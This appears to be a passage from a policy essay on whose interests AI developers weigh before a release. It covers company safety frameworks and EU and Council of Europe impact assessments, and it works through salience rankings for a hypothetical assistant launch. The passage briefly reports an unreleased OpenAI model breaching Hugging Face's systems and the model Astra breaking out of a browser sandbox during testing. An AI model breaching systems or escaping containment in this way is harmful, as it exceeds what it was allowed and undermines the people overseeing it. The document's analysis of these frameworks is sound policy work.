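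A change in public opinion doesn't explain the executives' change of mind very well either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February, seven months before Amodei's essay. The polls are not strictly comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", but they show no sign of a surge. Perhaps the approaching elections made an existing opinion matter more, in which case it influenced the companies as a form of power.

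In any case, such polls measure perceived legitimacy and cannot settle whether AI really is moving too fast.

A claim can also gain standing while the people making it do not. Two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, a protest outside his company ended in four arrests, as KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported. Some campaigners lose support because of their methods. Fortune (2026) describes a split between Pause AI, which rejects breaking the law, and Stop AI, whose founders favoured civil disobedience. Callers told police that one of those founders had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. It would be unfair to hold such a threat against the hundreds of people who marched peacefully in July, or against their argument.

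### Who may speak for people who cannot?

A campaigner does not need anyone's permission to point out a danger. If he warns that AI might kill everyone, he is one of the people at risk and can speak for himself. He does need some standing to say what other people want, and needs it most when he bargains for them, for instance by agreeing to drop their objection to a photo editor if the developer adds a filter.

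Three tests help when a representative's standing is doubted: authorisation (whether the people she represents chose her), accountability (whether they can question or remove her if she serves them badly) and knowledge (whether she understands their situation).

| Who speaks, and for whom | Authorisation | Accountability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helpline, for future victims of abusive pictures | None, since they do not know they will be victims | Indirect, through present victims who can complain | Good, from earlier cases |
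| People who post under #keep4o, for all attached users | None beyond themselves | None | Good about themselves, uncertain about others |
| An elected legislator, for her voters | Yes | Yes, at elections | Varies |
| A campaigner, for people born in 2100 | None | None | Perhaps good on the risk, poor on their wishes |
| A developer's chief executive, for the public | None | Mainly to the board and investors | Good on the technology |

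The #keep4o posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, averaging nearly four posts each. Those people may have described their loss accurately, but users who were glad to leave GPT-4o had little reason to post under that hashtag.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, addresses the last row of the table and objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei's plan would partly meet this objection by giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its safety promises, but they have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should accept. Elected legislators have that mandate, though 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither main US party to do a good job on AI.

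People who are not yet born can't authorise or dismiss anyone, so no representative of theirs can pass those two tests. A public body can provide a partial substitute. Wales, for example, has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, appointed by ministers under a law that an elected assembly passed. Such a representative can speak most reliably about interests that almost anyone would have, such as being alive and having a habitable planet, but would be guessing if she told a developer whether people in 2100 will want AI companions.

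Relatives often know the most about living people who can't speak for themselves. The daughter of a man with advanced dementia can say whether an AI monitor in his care home frightens him. But if the monitor lowers the fees she pays, the developer should also ask a nurse or an independent advocate.

A representative can pass the knowledge test and still be the wrong choice if the developer picked her because she was likely to agree. Suppose ten groups could speak for people in abusive pictures. Three would accept a photo editor with a filter, and seven want the company to remove it. A developer that invites those three will get unanimous approval. If it had drawn three groups by lot, the chance of getting only those three would have been

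3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8 = 1/120,

which is less than 1%. The approval therefore shows how the developer chose its panel and very little about what the victims want. Nobody on the panel has to be dishonest for this to happen, and the managers may sincerely think that they invited the most reasonable groups.

The developer could let the ten groups choose their own delegates, or select them by lot. It should publish the names of those it asked and those who refused, and let members publish their dissent before the launch. It should also fix their pay in advance, so that a group that objects to the photo editor does not lose its funding just before the next release.

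## Whose harms release procedures count at present

A helpline's objection to a photo editor changes the launch only if somebody at the company has to act on it. The largest AI developers have published procedures that set out which dangers oblige them to delay or restrict a model, and who decides. They wrote these procedures with catastrophes in mind. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon has to wait for safeguards, but the same procedures would not delay a generator that makes sexual pictures of a private individual.

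### What can hold up a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

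Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it would create an unprecedented one. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can act without them, though the company's board can reverse the decision. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, for instance on biology. The people a model could harm have no role in this process.

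OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that November, still list the same three categories.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets an even higher bar for harm. It addresses catastrophic risk, by which the company means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds cover help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage, and AI that could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams.

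Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates the steps it plans to take regardless from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to taking the industry-wide steps on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Under version 2 of its policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

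Anthropic also wants outsiders to review its published risk reports. At the threshold for automated research, it plans to use at least one reviewer who is expert, candid and "disinterested". This makes sense for someone checking test results, but it would exclude the woman in the picture, who has a strong interest in the outcome, so she would need another way into the process.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, where someone could use a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. It also includes an exploratory approach to AI systems that might undermine human control. Before a general release, the company's own governance bodies have to accept a written argument that the model is safe enough.

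OpenAI removed a similar category, persuasion, in 2025 because the harms did not fit its definition of severe. A year later, manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm. The harms it covers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

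| | Harm the company has in mind | Is manipulation included? | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | No | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse it |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion lost in one incident | Yes, mostly through monitoring after launch | As above, with oversight by the board of its Irish company for EU purposes |
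| Anthropic | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Not as a threshold of its own | In version 2, chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm on a large scale | Yes | The company's governance bodies |

The law can widen the list of harms a developer considers, but it may not change the launch. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may address most manipulation better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also stresses that its older framework, which does not cover manipulation, "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks.

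### OpenAI delays Astra

The procedures can protect people who have no influence over the developer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that its next model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, it broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

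OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other layers of protection to catch some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. The company planned to make Astra widely available but to give its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people who defend computer systems.

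Most of the people this protected had never complained to OpenAI, and few would have known they had anything to complain about. A hospital with an undiscovered flaw in its records system is in the same position as the unsuspecting neighbours of a nuclear plant in the 1997 paper. The hospital will not write to OpenAI, but a capability threshold does not depend on complaints from the people it protects.

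OpenAI's customers bore some of the burden of the extra checks. The company warned them that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security.

A developer that cared only about powerful parties would also have had good reasons to hold Astra back, so the decision does not prove that OpenAI puts powerless people first. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The US government had also shown in June that it would restrict models over cybersecurity. The announcement does not show how much each reason mattered.

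### The parties below the thresholds

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

Fake sexual pictures of real people come close to meeting all five criteria. An image generator can cause this harm in an obvious way, and engineers can measure the danger by giving it a thousand test photographs and counting how often it undresses the person shown. People already made such pictures in 2021, but doing so usually took more skill or effort, so the scale and ease are arguably new. Once a picture has spread, nobody can reliably remove every copy.

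The harm does not meet the severity threshold. Even Grok's mass posting of sexualised images did not obviously kill or gravely injure thousands of people. An incident on that scale might qualify if OpenAI counts lasting psychological damage as grave injury, but its definition leaves this unclear.

Lost work fails for a different reason. If AI displaced 5 million people who had each earned $40,000 a year, they would lose

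5,000,000 × $40,000 = $200 billion

in a year, which is in the range of OpenAI's figure for economic damage. An economist would want to subtract what other people gained. But even without that correction, the loss builds up slowly and governments can replace some of the income, so the harm is neither immediate nor impossible to remedy.

Harms to children who talk to chatbots are hard to count. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each after a separate conversation, the deaths would exceed the threshold of 50 in OpenAI's legal framework but would not meet its requirement that they arise from a single incident. The framework's definition leaves room for other severe harms, but none of its four categories (cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control) was designed to cover a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager.

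| Party | Can the harm reach a company's release threshold? | What the party mostly relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| People whose computer systems an attacker could enter | Yes | |
| Everyone at risk from a catastrophe, including people born in 2100 | Yes | |
| People in sexual pictures | No, on the usual reading of "severe" | Filters and usage policies |
| Children who confide in a chatbot | Probably not | Product tests, age checks and parental controls |
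| Illustrators and translators | No | Copyright law, licences and public support |
| Data workers | No | Contracts and employment law |
| Neighbours of a data centre | No | Environmental permits |
| Users attached to an old model | No | The company's notice period |

The hunger striker outside Anthropic's office is protesting against a kind of danger that the company has written a policy about. His concern is therefore central to its release procedure, but he has no role in that procedure.

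Lower-priority parties still get some attention. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for an October 2026 update, includes tests of answers to users under 18 and two kinds of mental health test, one of which uses simulated users who try to draw out bad answers.

These safeguards may prevent far more everyday harm than the catastrophic thresholds do. But the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for the mental health tests, so a bad result does not oblige the chief executive to delay the model. A usage policy constrains a launch even less, because it binds the user rather than the developer. It lets the developer ban a man after he has made a sexual picture of his former partner, but it doesn't stop the developer from releasing a tool that can make such pictures.

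### What European assessments would add

Public bodies start from a wider list of harms. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, who will supervise it, and how people can complain.

The duty falls on deployers, not on the company that built the model. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems for recruitment, education and policing. It also covers banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens job applicants with AI would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same software would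 not.

This would help the defendant when a court uses software to predict whether he will reoffend. It does little for the woman in the picture, because a general image generator is not on the high-risk list and the man who misuses it at home is not a public body. The assessment also comes after the developer has released the system, so it can influence the release only indirectly, for instance if public bodies refuse to buy a model whose maker cannot answer their questions.

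The duty is not yet in force, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The same agreement added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. For the people depicted, a ban is simpler than an assessment, because a regulator can test whether a product makes such images without first weighing anyone's interests.

Affected people have only a weak right to take part in the assessment. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted deployers to involve their representatives as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond. The final law includes only a statement in its preamble that deployers could involve them where appropriate, and the preamble creates no duty.

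The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, gives affected people a larger role. In November 2024 its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments and companies can choose to use it. It combines an analysis of the context, a process for involving stakeholders, an assessment of risks and effects, and a plan for reducing them.

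HUDERIA grew out of a proposal by Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, which the Alan Turing Institute in Britain published in 2022. Its version of salience gives priority to people with the greatest needs, and to those who are likely to be affected by the system but have little influence over it. The cook would come before the television presenter, because her limited influence now counts in her favour.

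A rule that favours need and lack of influence would, on its own, also favour the man the developer banned. The proposal avoids most of this problem by tying needs to rights, since he has no right to make sexual pictures of other people. But someone still has to decide which rights are at stake, so needs-based salience depends on a judgement of legitimacy just as much as the 1997 model does.

The proposed process begins with the project team, which describes the system, lists the people it might affect and answers many questions about risk. A digital form then produces a report on what the team should do next and how much outside involvement would be proportionate. The team next plans how to involve people and considers how its members' backgrounds might limit what they see. Affected people then join the team to judge how severe the harms are and plan how to reduce them.

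That gives them more influence than any of the three company frameworks. The process is weakest at the start, because the team has to estimate the risks before it has met the people who bear them, and its estimate helps decide how many of them it will meet. A team that has never thought about labelling work in Nairobi may score the project as low-risk and consult only a few customers. Leslie and colleagues have teams revisit the analysis later, which should catch some omissions, provided someone outside the team can point them out.

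The method also suits systems with known uses better than general-purpose ones. A court knows where it will use its software and on whom, but the maker of a general image generator would have to guess at thousands of uses. The template for the opening analysis alone runs to about 130 pages. A large developer can manage that, but a small one may fill it in carelessly or not at all.

### Whom developers consult in practice

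Neither needs-based salience nor public guidance on AI seems to have much effect on whom companies consult. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the guidance with practice in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, charities and UN bodies, but excluded company-written guidance. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

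In the guidance, 26 of the 29 organisations recommended involving stakeholders to share power over decisions, and 22 hoped it would help teams anticipate risks. The practitioners, however, most often wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%) and to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people their system affected, and those who chose such reasons ranked them least important.

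About 58% of respondents had involved typical users, 11% had involved people who were affected but did not use the system, and 4% had involved the general public. Yet 32% thought their system affected non-users, and 28% thought it affected the public.

Kallina and colleagues found no significant sign that teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. With so few teams involving the public, their test could have missed a real difference. But the percentages support a simpler conclusion. About 36 of the 130 respondents thought their system affected the public, and about 5 had involved it. Even if all 5 were among the 36, the other 31 had left the public out, which is

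31/36 ≈ 86%.

The same calculation for affected non-users gives 28 out of 42, so at least two-thirds of the teams that expected to affect such people had not involved them.

Teams also consulted people late. They mostly showed people a prototype or tested whether they could use it, after management had already decided the system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or affected people to decide that purpose. For the image generator, this would mean deciding to include a photo editor and then asking a few customers where to put its button.

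The salience model predicts this pattern well. Customers can withhold money and regulators can impose fines, so companies listen to customers and check the law. One interviewee had told managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group, and found that they would act "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". Eight of the ten interviewees thought stakeholders' views might conflict with their company's commercial interests. Seven thought those views might contradict the beliefs of managers or colleagues, who had sometimes invested their careers in the original plan.

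The people studied do not decide when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model. The respondents worked in many industries, and three-quarters of them came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The interviewees had volunteered and seem to have cared more than most about involving outsiders, so practice elsewhere may be worse. It might be better at a large developer with a team dedicated to involving outsiders, though the published frameworks give little reason to expect that.

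*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) examines involvement from the perspective of people who are not the intended users. It draws on interviews to develop three ideals of participation, each building on the one before: informedness, consent and agency. People have to know that a system involves them before they can agree to it, and they need some power over it for their agreement to mean much. The types of stakeholder it describes include the reluctant data contributor and the well-intentioned practitioner, the second of which would fit many of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees.

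Safety documents help inform people who know about them and can follow a table of test results, but they do nothing to secure consent. Nobody can get consent in advance from every person whose photograph might end up in an image generator, but a developer can design the product to require consent each time. The photo editor could refuse to alter a real face unless that person had registered it and approved the request. This rule would block a customer who wants to brighten a picture of his late grandmother, so the developer would need an exception that other people could not abuse. The rule would still give the cook a form of control that a seat on a panel would not.

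### Should the thresholds be wider?

The best argument for narrow thresholds is that a developer can easily lose sight of the gravest harm among hundreds of smaller ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the changes as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer categories, though others worried about the changes. Outsiders can also check more easily whether the company has kept to a short list.

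False alarms are another reason for a short list. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that a harmless model is dangerous, and that the tests are independent. With three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

With 40 tests it is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If a release procedure wrongly stopped almost every launch, a company would soon start ignoring it, and might then ignore a warning about biological weapons too.

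This argument works only if every alarm has the same consequence. A developer may have to keep a model that could help start a pandemic inside the company, but it can switch off a photo editor that undresses people and still sell the rest of the image generator. If the consequence is limited to one feature, a false alarm is much less disruptive, and the developer can accept more thresholds.

Narrow thresholds are also less binding than they look. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the advisory group. The company may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do this, it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Anthropic's policy also leaves the company free to depart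 from the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. A regulator could hold a developer to a threshold more firmly, whether the list of harms was short or long.

The argument that smaller harms should be handled elsewhere is more convincing when someone else can handle them. OpenAI thought that many problems of persuasion needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that some did, but replied that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". That seems right, because a developer can reduce a danger before launch even if schools and governments also have work to do. The reply is particularly strong for sexual pictures, because those who protect people after release usually step in once the pictures have spread.

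A developer could keep its thresholds for catastrophes such as pandemics and add a second set for particular features such as the photo editor. Each of these features would have a published limit, a test, and a named person who has to keep the feature off if it fails the test. The limit should depend on how many people the feature is likely to harm, just as OpenAI's definition of severe harm depends on how many people die or suffer grave injury. A limit on the share of bad requests that get through would not be enough. If people make 100,000 requests a month for sexual pictures of real people and the filter stops 99% of them, 1,000 pictures still get through. If the product becomes ten times as popular, the same filter lets through 10,000.

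Choosing the limit is a moral decision as well as a technical one. Engineers can estimate that 1,000 pictures a month will get through, but their expertise does not qualify them to judge whether a popular photo editor justifies that harm. A helpline for victims could at least have a say in the limit before the launch, and a regulator could refuse to let the company raise it later in response to disappointing sales.

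## One release ranked under four versions of the model

A published limit determines when a developer must keep one feature off, but several parties may still want different things from the product as a whole.

Suppose a developer is six weeks from launching an assistant that edits photos of people and answers phone calls. The developer plans to sell it to adults and call centres. The scores in this example are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

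| Party | What the party wants | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | A launch on the agreed date | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large business customer | The call-answering service it ordered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult whose photograph someone may sexually alter | No such picture of her | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Child who passes the age check | Protection from a product made for adults | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
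| Call-centre worker | To keep her job | 0 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| Campaigner | Cancellation of the whole product | 0 | ? | 1 | 1 |

The investors can withhold their next payment. The business customer, which runs call centres, has power because large business users can considerably influence the companies that supply their models, as Hopkins and colleagues note. Its claim is not urgent, because its current telephone system will work until next year.

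The adult has never heard of the assistant, so her point for urgency depends on what she would find unacceptable if she knew about it. The child is 12 and typed a false year of birth. Nobody has tested how the assistant responds to a distressed child.

The question marks stand for disagreements. People dispute whether a displaced worker has any claim on the developer. The campaigner believes faked pictures and human-sounding voices will damage everyone's trust in what they see and hear, and the release team is divided over whether that damage could justify cancelling the product.

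Severity here means the harm the release itself could do to a party, scored from 0 (none) to 3 (grave or permanent). The investors get 0 because the release would not hurt them, though a delay would cost them money.

### The four rankings

Rule A is the original count, *p* + *l* + *u*, which people still teach as advice. PMI (2026), the professional body for project managers, describes salience as a way to set priorities, in which "the more a stakeholder holds, the higher the priority".

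Rule B counts only power and urgency, the two attributes that Hopkins and colleagues kept.

Rule C starts with the original count and adds a point for harm, as Jauhar and colleagues do. A party gets the point if its severity score is above 0.

Rule D requires legitimacy for entry, as one of the definitions in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* does, and then ranks the admitted parties by severity, *s*. Power does not affect the score, *l* × *s*, and urgency affects only how soon the team acts. The guidance in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) is fairly similar, since its salience questions resemble the needs-based ones that Leslie and colleagues proposed.

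The next table gives each party's rank, with its score in brackets, if the team sets both disputed legitimacy scores to 0.

| Party | A: original count | B: power and urgency | C: count plus harm | D: legitimacy, then severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 1st (3) | 1st (2) | Joint 1st (3) | Joint 3rd (0) |
| Business customer | Joint 2nd (2) | Joint 2nd (1) | Joint 4th (2) | Joint 3rd (0) |
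| Adult in the photograph | Joint 2nd (2) | Joint 2nd (1) | Joint 1st (3) | Joint 1st (3) |
| Child | Joint 2nd (2) | Joint 2nd (1) | Joint 1st (3) | Joint 1st (3) |
| Call-centre worker | Joint 5th (1) | Joint 2nd (1) | Joint 4th (2) | Excluded |
| Campaigner | Joint 5th (1) | Joint 2nd (1) | Joint 4th (2) | Excluded |

Under rule A, the investors come first, and a company that can wait until next year ties with a 12-year-old who may be in danger. The adult would rank higher if she found a powerful ally. Khurram and colleagues report that Neville and Menguc proposed measuring the salience of coalitions, since stakeholders often combine around an issue. If the business customer feared a scandal and joined the adult in asking the developer to drop the photo editor, together they would have power, legitimacy and urgency and would score 3, level with the investors. This prediction is believable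 and suggests whom the campaigner should contact first, but the adult's reasons for wanting the editor dropped would be the same as before.

Counting attributes sometimes fails even to predict which party managers will put first. In *Rethinking the salience of not-for-profit and for-profit stakeholders of a firm*, Khurram and Pestre (2017) point out that yes-or-no attributes cannot explain why managers sometimes put a party with one attribute ahead of a party with all three. This may be because a lot of one attribute can outweigh a little of each.

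Rule B leaves five of the six parties tied at 1, because the business customer has power without urgency and the other four have urgency without power.

Under Rule C, the adult and the child only tie with the investors, and even that tie depends on a narrow reading of harm. Jauhar and colleagues use a list of harms that includes losing money, so a team that counted what the investors would lose if the product failed would give them a fourth point and put them ahead again.

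Adding still more attributes could make matters worse. Khurram and colleagues found that researchers had proposed adding proximity, frequency of contact, organisation and status to the original three attributes, for a total of seven. The investors sit on the board, meet the chief executive every month, act together and are well regarded, so they would score 7, while the adult would still score 2.

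Rule D ranks the adult and the child first. It gives them no extra weight for the dependence on the developer that worries Douglas and colleagues, but they would still rank first here if the rule multiplied by vulnerability.

### When the disputed claims count

Now suppose the release team decides that the worker's and the campaigner's claims are legitimate and changes both scores from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Worker before | Worker after | Campaigner before | Campaigner after |
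|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Joint 5th (1) | Joint 2nd (2) | Joint 5th (1) | Joint 2nd (2) |
| B | Joint 2nd (1) | Joint 2nd (1) | Joint 2nd (1) | Joint 2nd (1) |
| C | Joint 4th (2) | Joint 1st (3) | Joint 4th (2) | Joint 1st (3) |
| D | Excluded | 3rd (2) | Excluded | 4th (1) |

Rule A raises each of them from low to moderate salience, still below the investors. Under rule D, they go from having no say to ranking above the investors. Under rule C, everyone except the business customer ties for first place, so the rule doesn't help a team that has to choose among them.

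Two features of rule D produce the larger change. Dropping power from the original count leaves *l* + *u*, so legitimacy makes up half of the highest possible score instead of a third. Making legitimacy an entry condition has a stronger effect, because a legitimacy score of 0 then gives the party a total of 0. Changing one legitimacy score always moves a party's total by 1 under rule A but by *s* under rule D, so under rule D the judgement matters most for the people who could suffer the worst harm.

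This affects the adult too. If a lawyer convinced the team that only the man who makes a sexual picture is to blame for it, her legitimacy would fall to 0. Her score would drop from 2 to 1 under rule A, but under rule D she would go from joint first to being excluded.

A team that stops rewarding power must therefore score legitimacy much more carefully. Managers who want to launch on time have a strong motive to give an awkward party a 0 for legitimacy, and under rule D a single 0 removes that party from the ranking. Someone with no stake in the launch date should do the scoring. Anyone who enters a 0 should have to state what the party is asking for and why the developer does not owe it.

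Stating what the party asks for often removes part of the disagreement. The worker might want the developer to keep call answering off the market, which is the disputed demand. She might also want the developer to stop exaggerating to her employer how well the assistant handles angry callers, which is a legitimate claim even if fair competition wrongs nobody. On that view, the first claim scores 0 and the second scores 1, so the team should score them separately.

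The campaigner's argument also needs two scores, because it might be good against the photo editor and weak against call answering. Neither score should change if she has glued herself to the office door in protest.

Some doubt will remain. Instead of forcing a yes or no, the team could estimate the probability *q* that a claim is legitimate and use *q* × *s*. If it thought there was a 40% chance that the worker's main claim was good, she would score

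0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

A rise to 60% would bring her score to 1.2. With a cut-off at 50%, the same rise would take her from 0 to the full 2. The lower score reflects the team's doubt about the claim and doesn't mean that losing her job would harm her less. Nobody can measure such a probability, and a manager can understate it as 10% instead of 40%, but a small error no longer removes a person from the decision.

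### From a ranking to a release

After ranking the parties, a developer still has to decide what to do about the product. Mitchell and Agle, two of the three people who devised the 1997 model, seem to accept this. *Stakeholder Prioritization Work* (Mitchell, Lee and Agle, 2017) lists tools for decisions with several objectives among the subjects for future research.

Rule D goes badly wrong if the team decides by its scores alone. The release harms neither the investors nor the business customer, so their interests would get no weight, and no option could beat cancellation. The same would be true of almost any product that could harm somebody. To compare release options, the team also has to count what people lose when it holds something back. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* has teams ask who would benefit from a system and who needs those benefits most. Here, those people might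 include a man who now waits 50 minutes on hold to report a lost bank card.

The table below covers only the six parties. Each party's weight, from 0 to 3, measures how much it would lose if the developer refused its claim, so the investors and the business customer get 1 each. The other numbers show how far each option meets a party's claim, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). All the numbers are illustrative.

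| Party and weight | Launch everything on time | Delay everything by three months | Launch only call answering, on time | Same, with a transition fund | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Child, 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Investors, 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Business customer, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker, 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Campaigner, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
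| Total if the team excludes the worker and campaigner | 2 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6 |
| Total if it admits them | 2 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 9 |

The most useful step is to separate the product into its parts. The adult objects to the photo editor but not to call answering. The child is at risk from the version the developer sells to the public. If the developer removes the editor and restricts the assistant to call centres, the adult and the child get what they need, the business customer gets its order, and the investors get a smaller launch on the date they wanted.

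Delaying the whole release does less for the adult and the child, because a filter built in three months would still miss some requests. It also holds up call answering without benefiting either of them. A delay helps only if the developer specifies the work it will do in that time and withholds the product if the work fails.

But the restricted launch puts the assistant in the worker's office. It protects the two highest-ranked parties but does nothing for her, and whether the team does anything more depends on the disputed score. If her claim is excluded, a transition fund counts as a small waste of the investors' money and lowers the total from 7.8 to 7.7. If her claim and the campaigner's are both admitted, the fund raises the total from 8.3 to 9.2, and without it the best option would be to cancel the release.

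The difference between 9.2 and 9 is too small to rely on. If the fund met only 0.3 of the worker's claim, the total would be 8.8 and cancellation would rank first. The team should therefore ask what a fund would achieve before taking credit for having one. Paying $5,000 each to retrain 400 workers would cost $2 million, or 5% of a $40 million contract, but $5,000 may not be enough to train someone for a new career.

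The developer does not know who the workers are, either. Only the business customer does, which gives it a kind of power that the 1997 paper leaves out. Khurram and colleagues call this "network centrality power", the ability to grant or withhold access to others. The developer should settle the fund, the notice period and the way to reach the workers before it signs the contract, while it still has something the customer wants.

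A restricted launch also needs a way for problems to reach the developer. Jauhar and colleagues describe Digi Yatra, a digital system for air passengers that began with a pilot at three Indian airports in 2022. Passengers immediately reported glitches on social media, but Jauhar and colleagues found little or no public information on whether those reports improved the system. In the invented case, callers whom the assistant misunderstands would need to reach a person, and someone at the developer would have to read their reports before the company sells the assistant to a second call centre.

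### Weight and veto

In the table, every party's claim has a weight, which other claims can outweigh. A veto removes an option whatever its total. The investors may have a veto in practice, if they can stop the wages, but it would come from their power. A party's high rank does not show whether it ought to have a veto.

If every party could veto every option, the developer could do nothing. The adult would block the full launch, the investors would block cancellation, and the worker would block the restricted launch unless the fund satisfied her. Jauhar and colleagues mention building consensus through discussion and adding up preferences by voting as two ways to bring the public into decisions. Requiring strict consensus would give everyone a veto, while giving everyone an equal vote would mean that a person who faces a ruined life counts for no more than one who faces a late delivery.

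A better approach is to limit a veto to the thing that would wrong the person who holds it. Suppose the developer later brings back the photo editor, and 1,000 people might appear in it. If each could veto the whole editor, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that it survived would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. If each could veto only edits of her own face, about ten people would refuse and the editor would still work for the other 990. The adult would be fully protected, provided the developer could recognise her face and did not treat her silence as permission.

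Of the ideals of participation that Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe, consent is roughly this narrow veto, while agency is closer to having some influence over what the company builds for everybody. The campaigner resembles another of their types, the "unsupported activist". She ranks below the adult under rule D but asks for far more, a veto over the entire product. The developer could give her the test results, a hearing and a written answer before the launch, and still refuse her that veto.

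The narrow veto does not work for the child, because a 12-year-old cannot consent to the risks of an adult product and his parents may not know he is using it. The developer should instead set a condition that applies without anyone having to invoke it. It should not sell the assistant to the public until the age check keeps out nearly all the children who try to pass it and tests show that the assistant responds safely to those who get through. The investors' wish for a larger launch can affect how many engineers work on those two problems, but it should not affect the condition.
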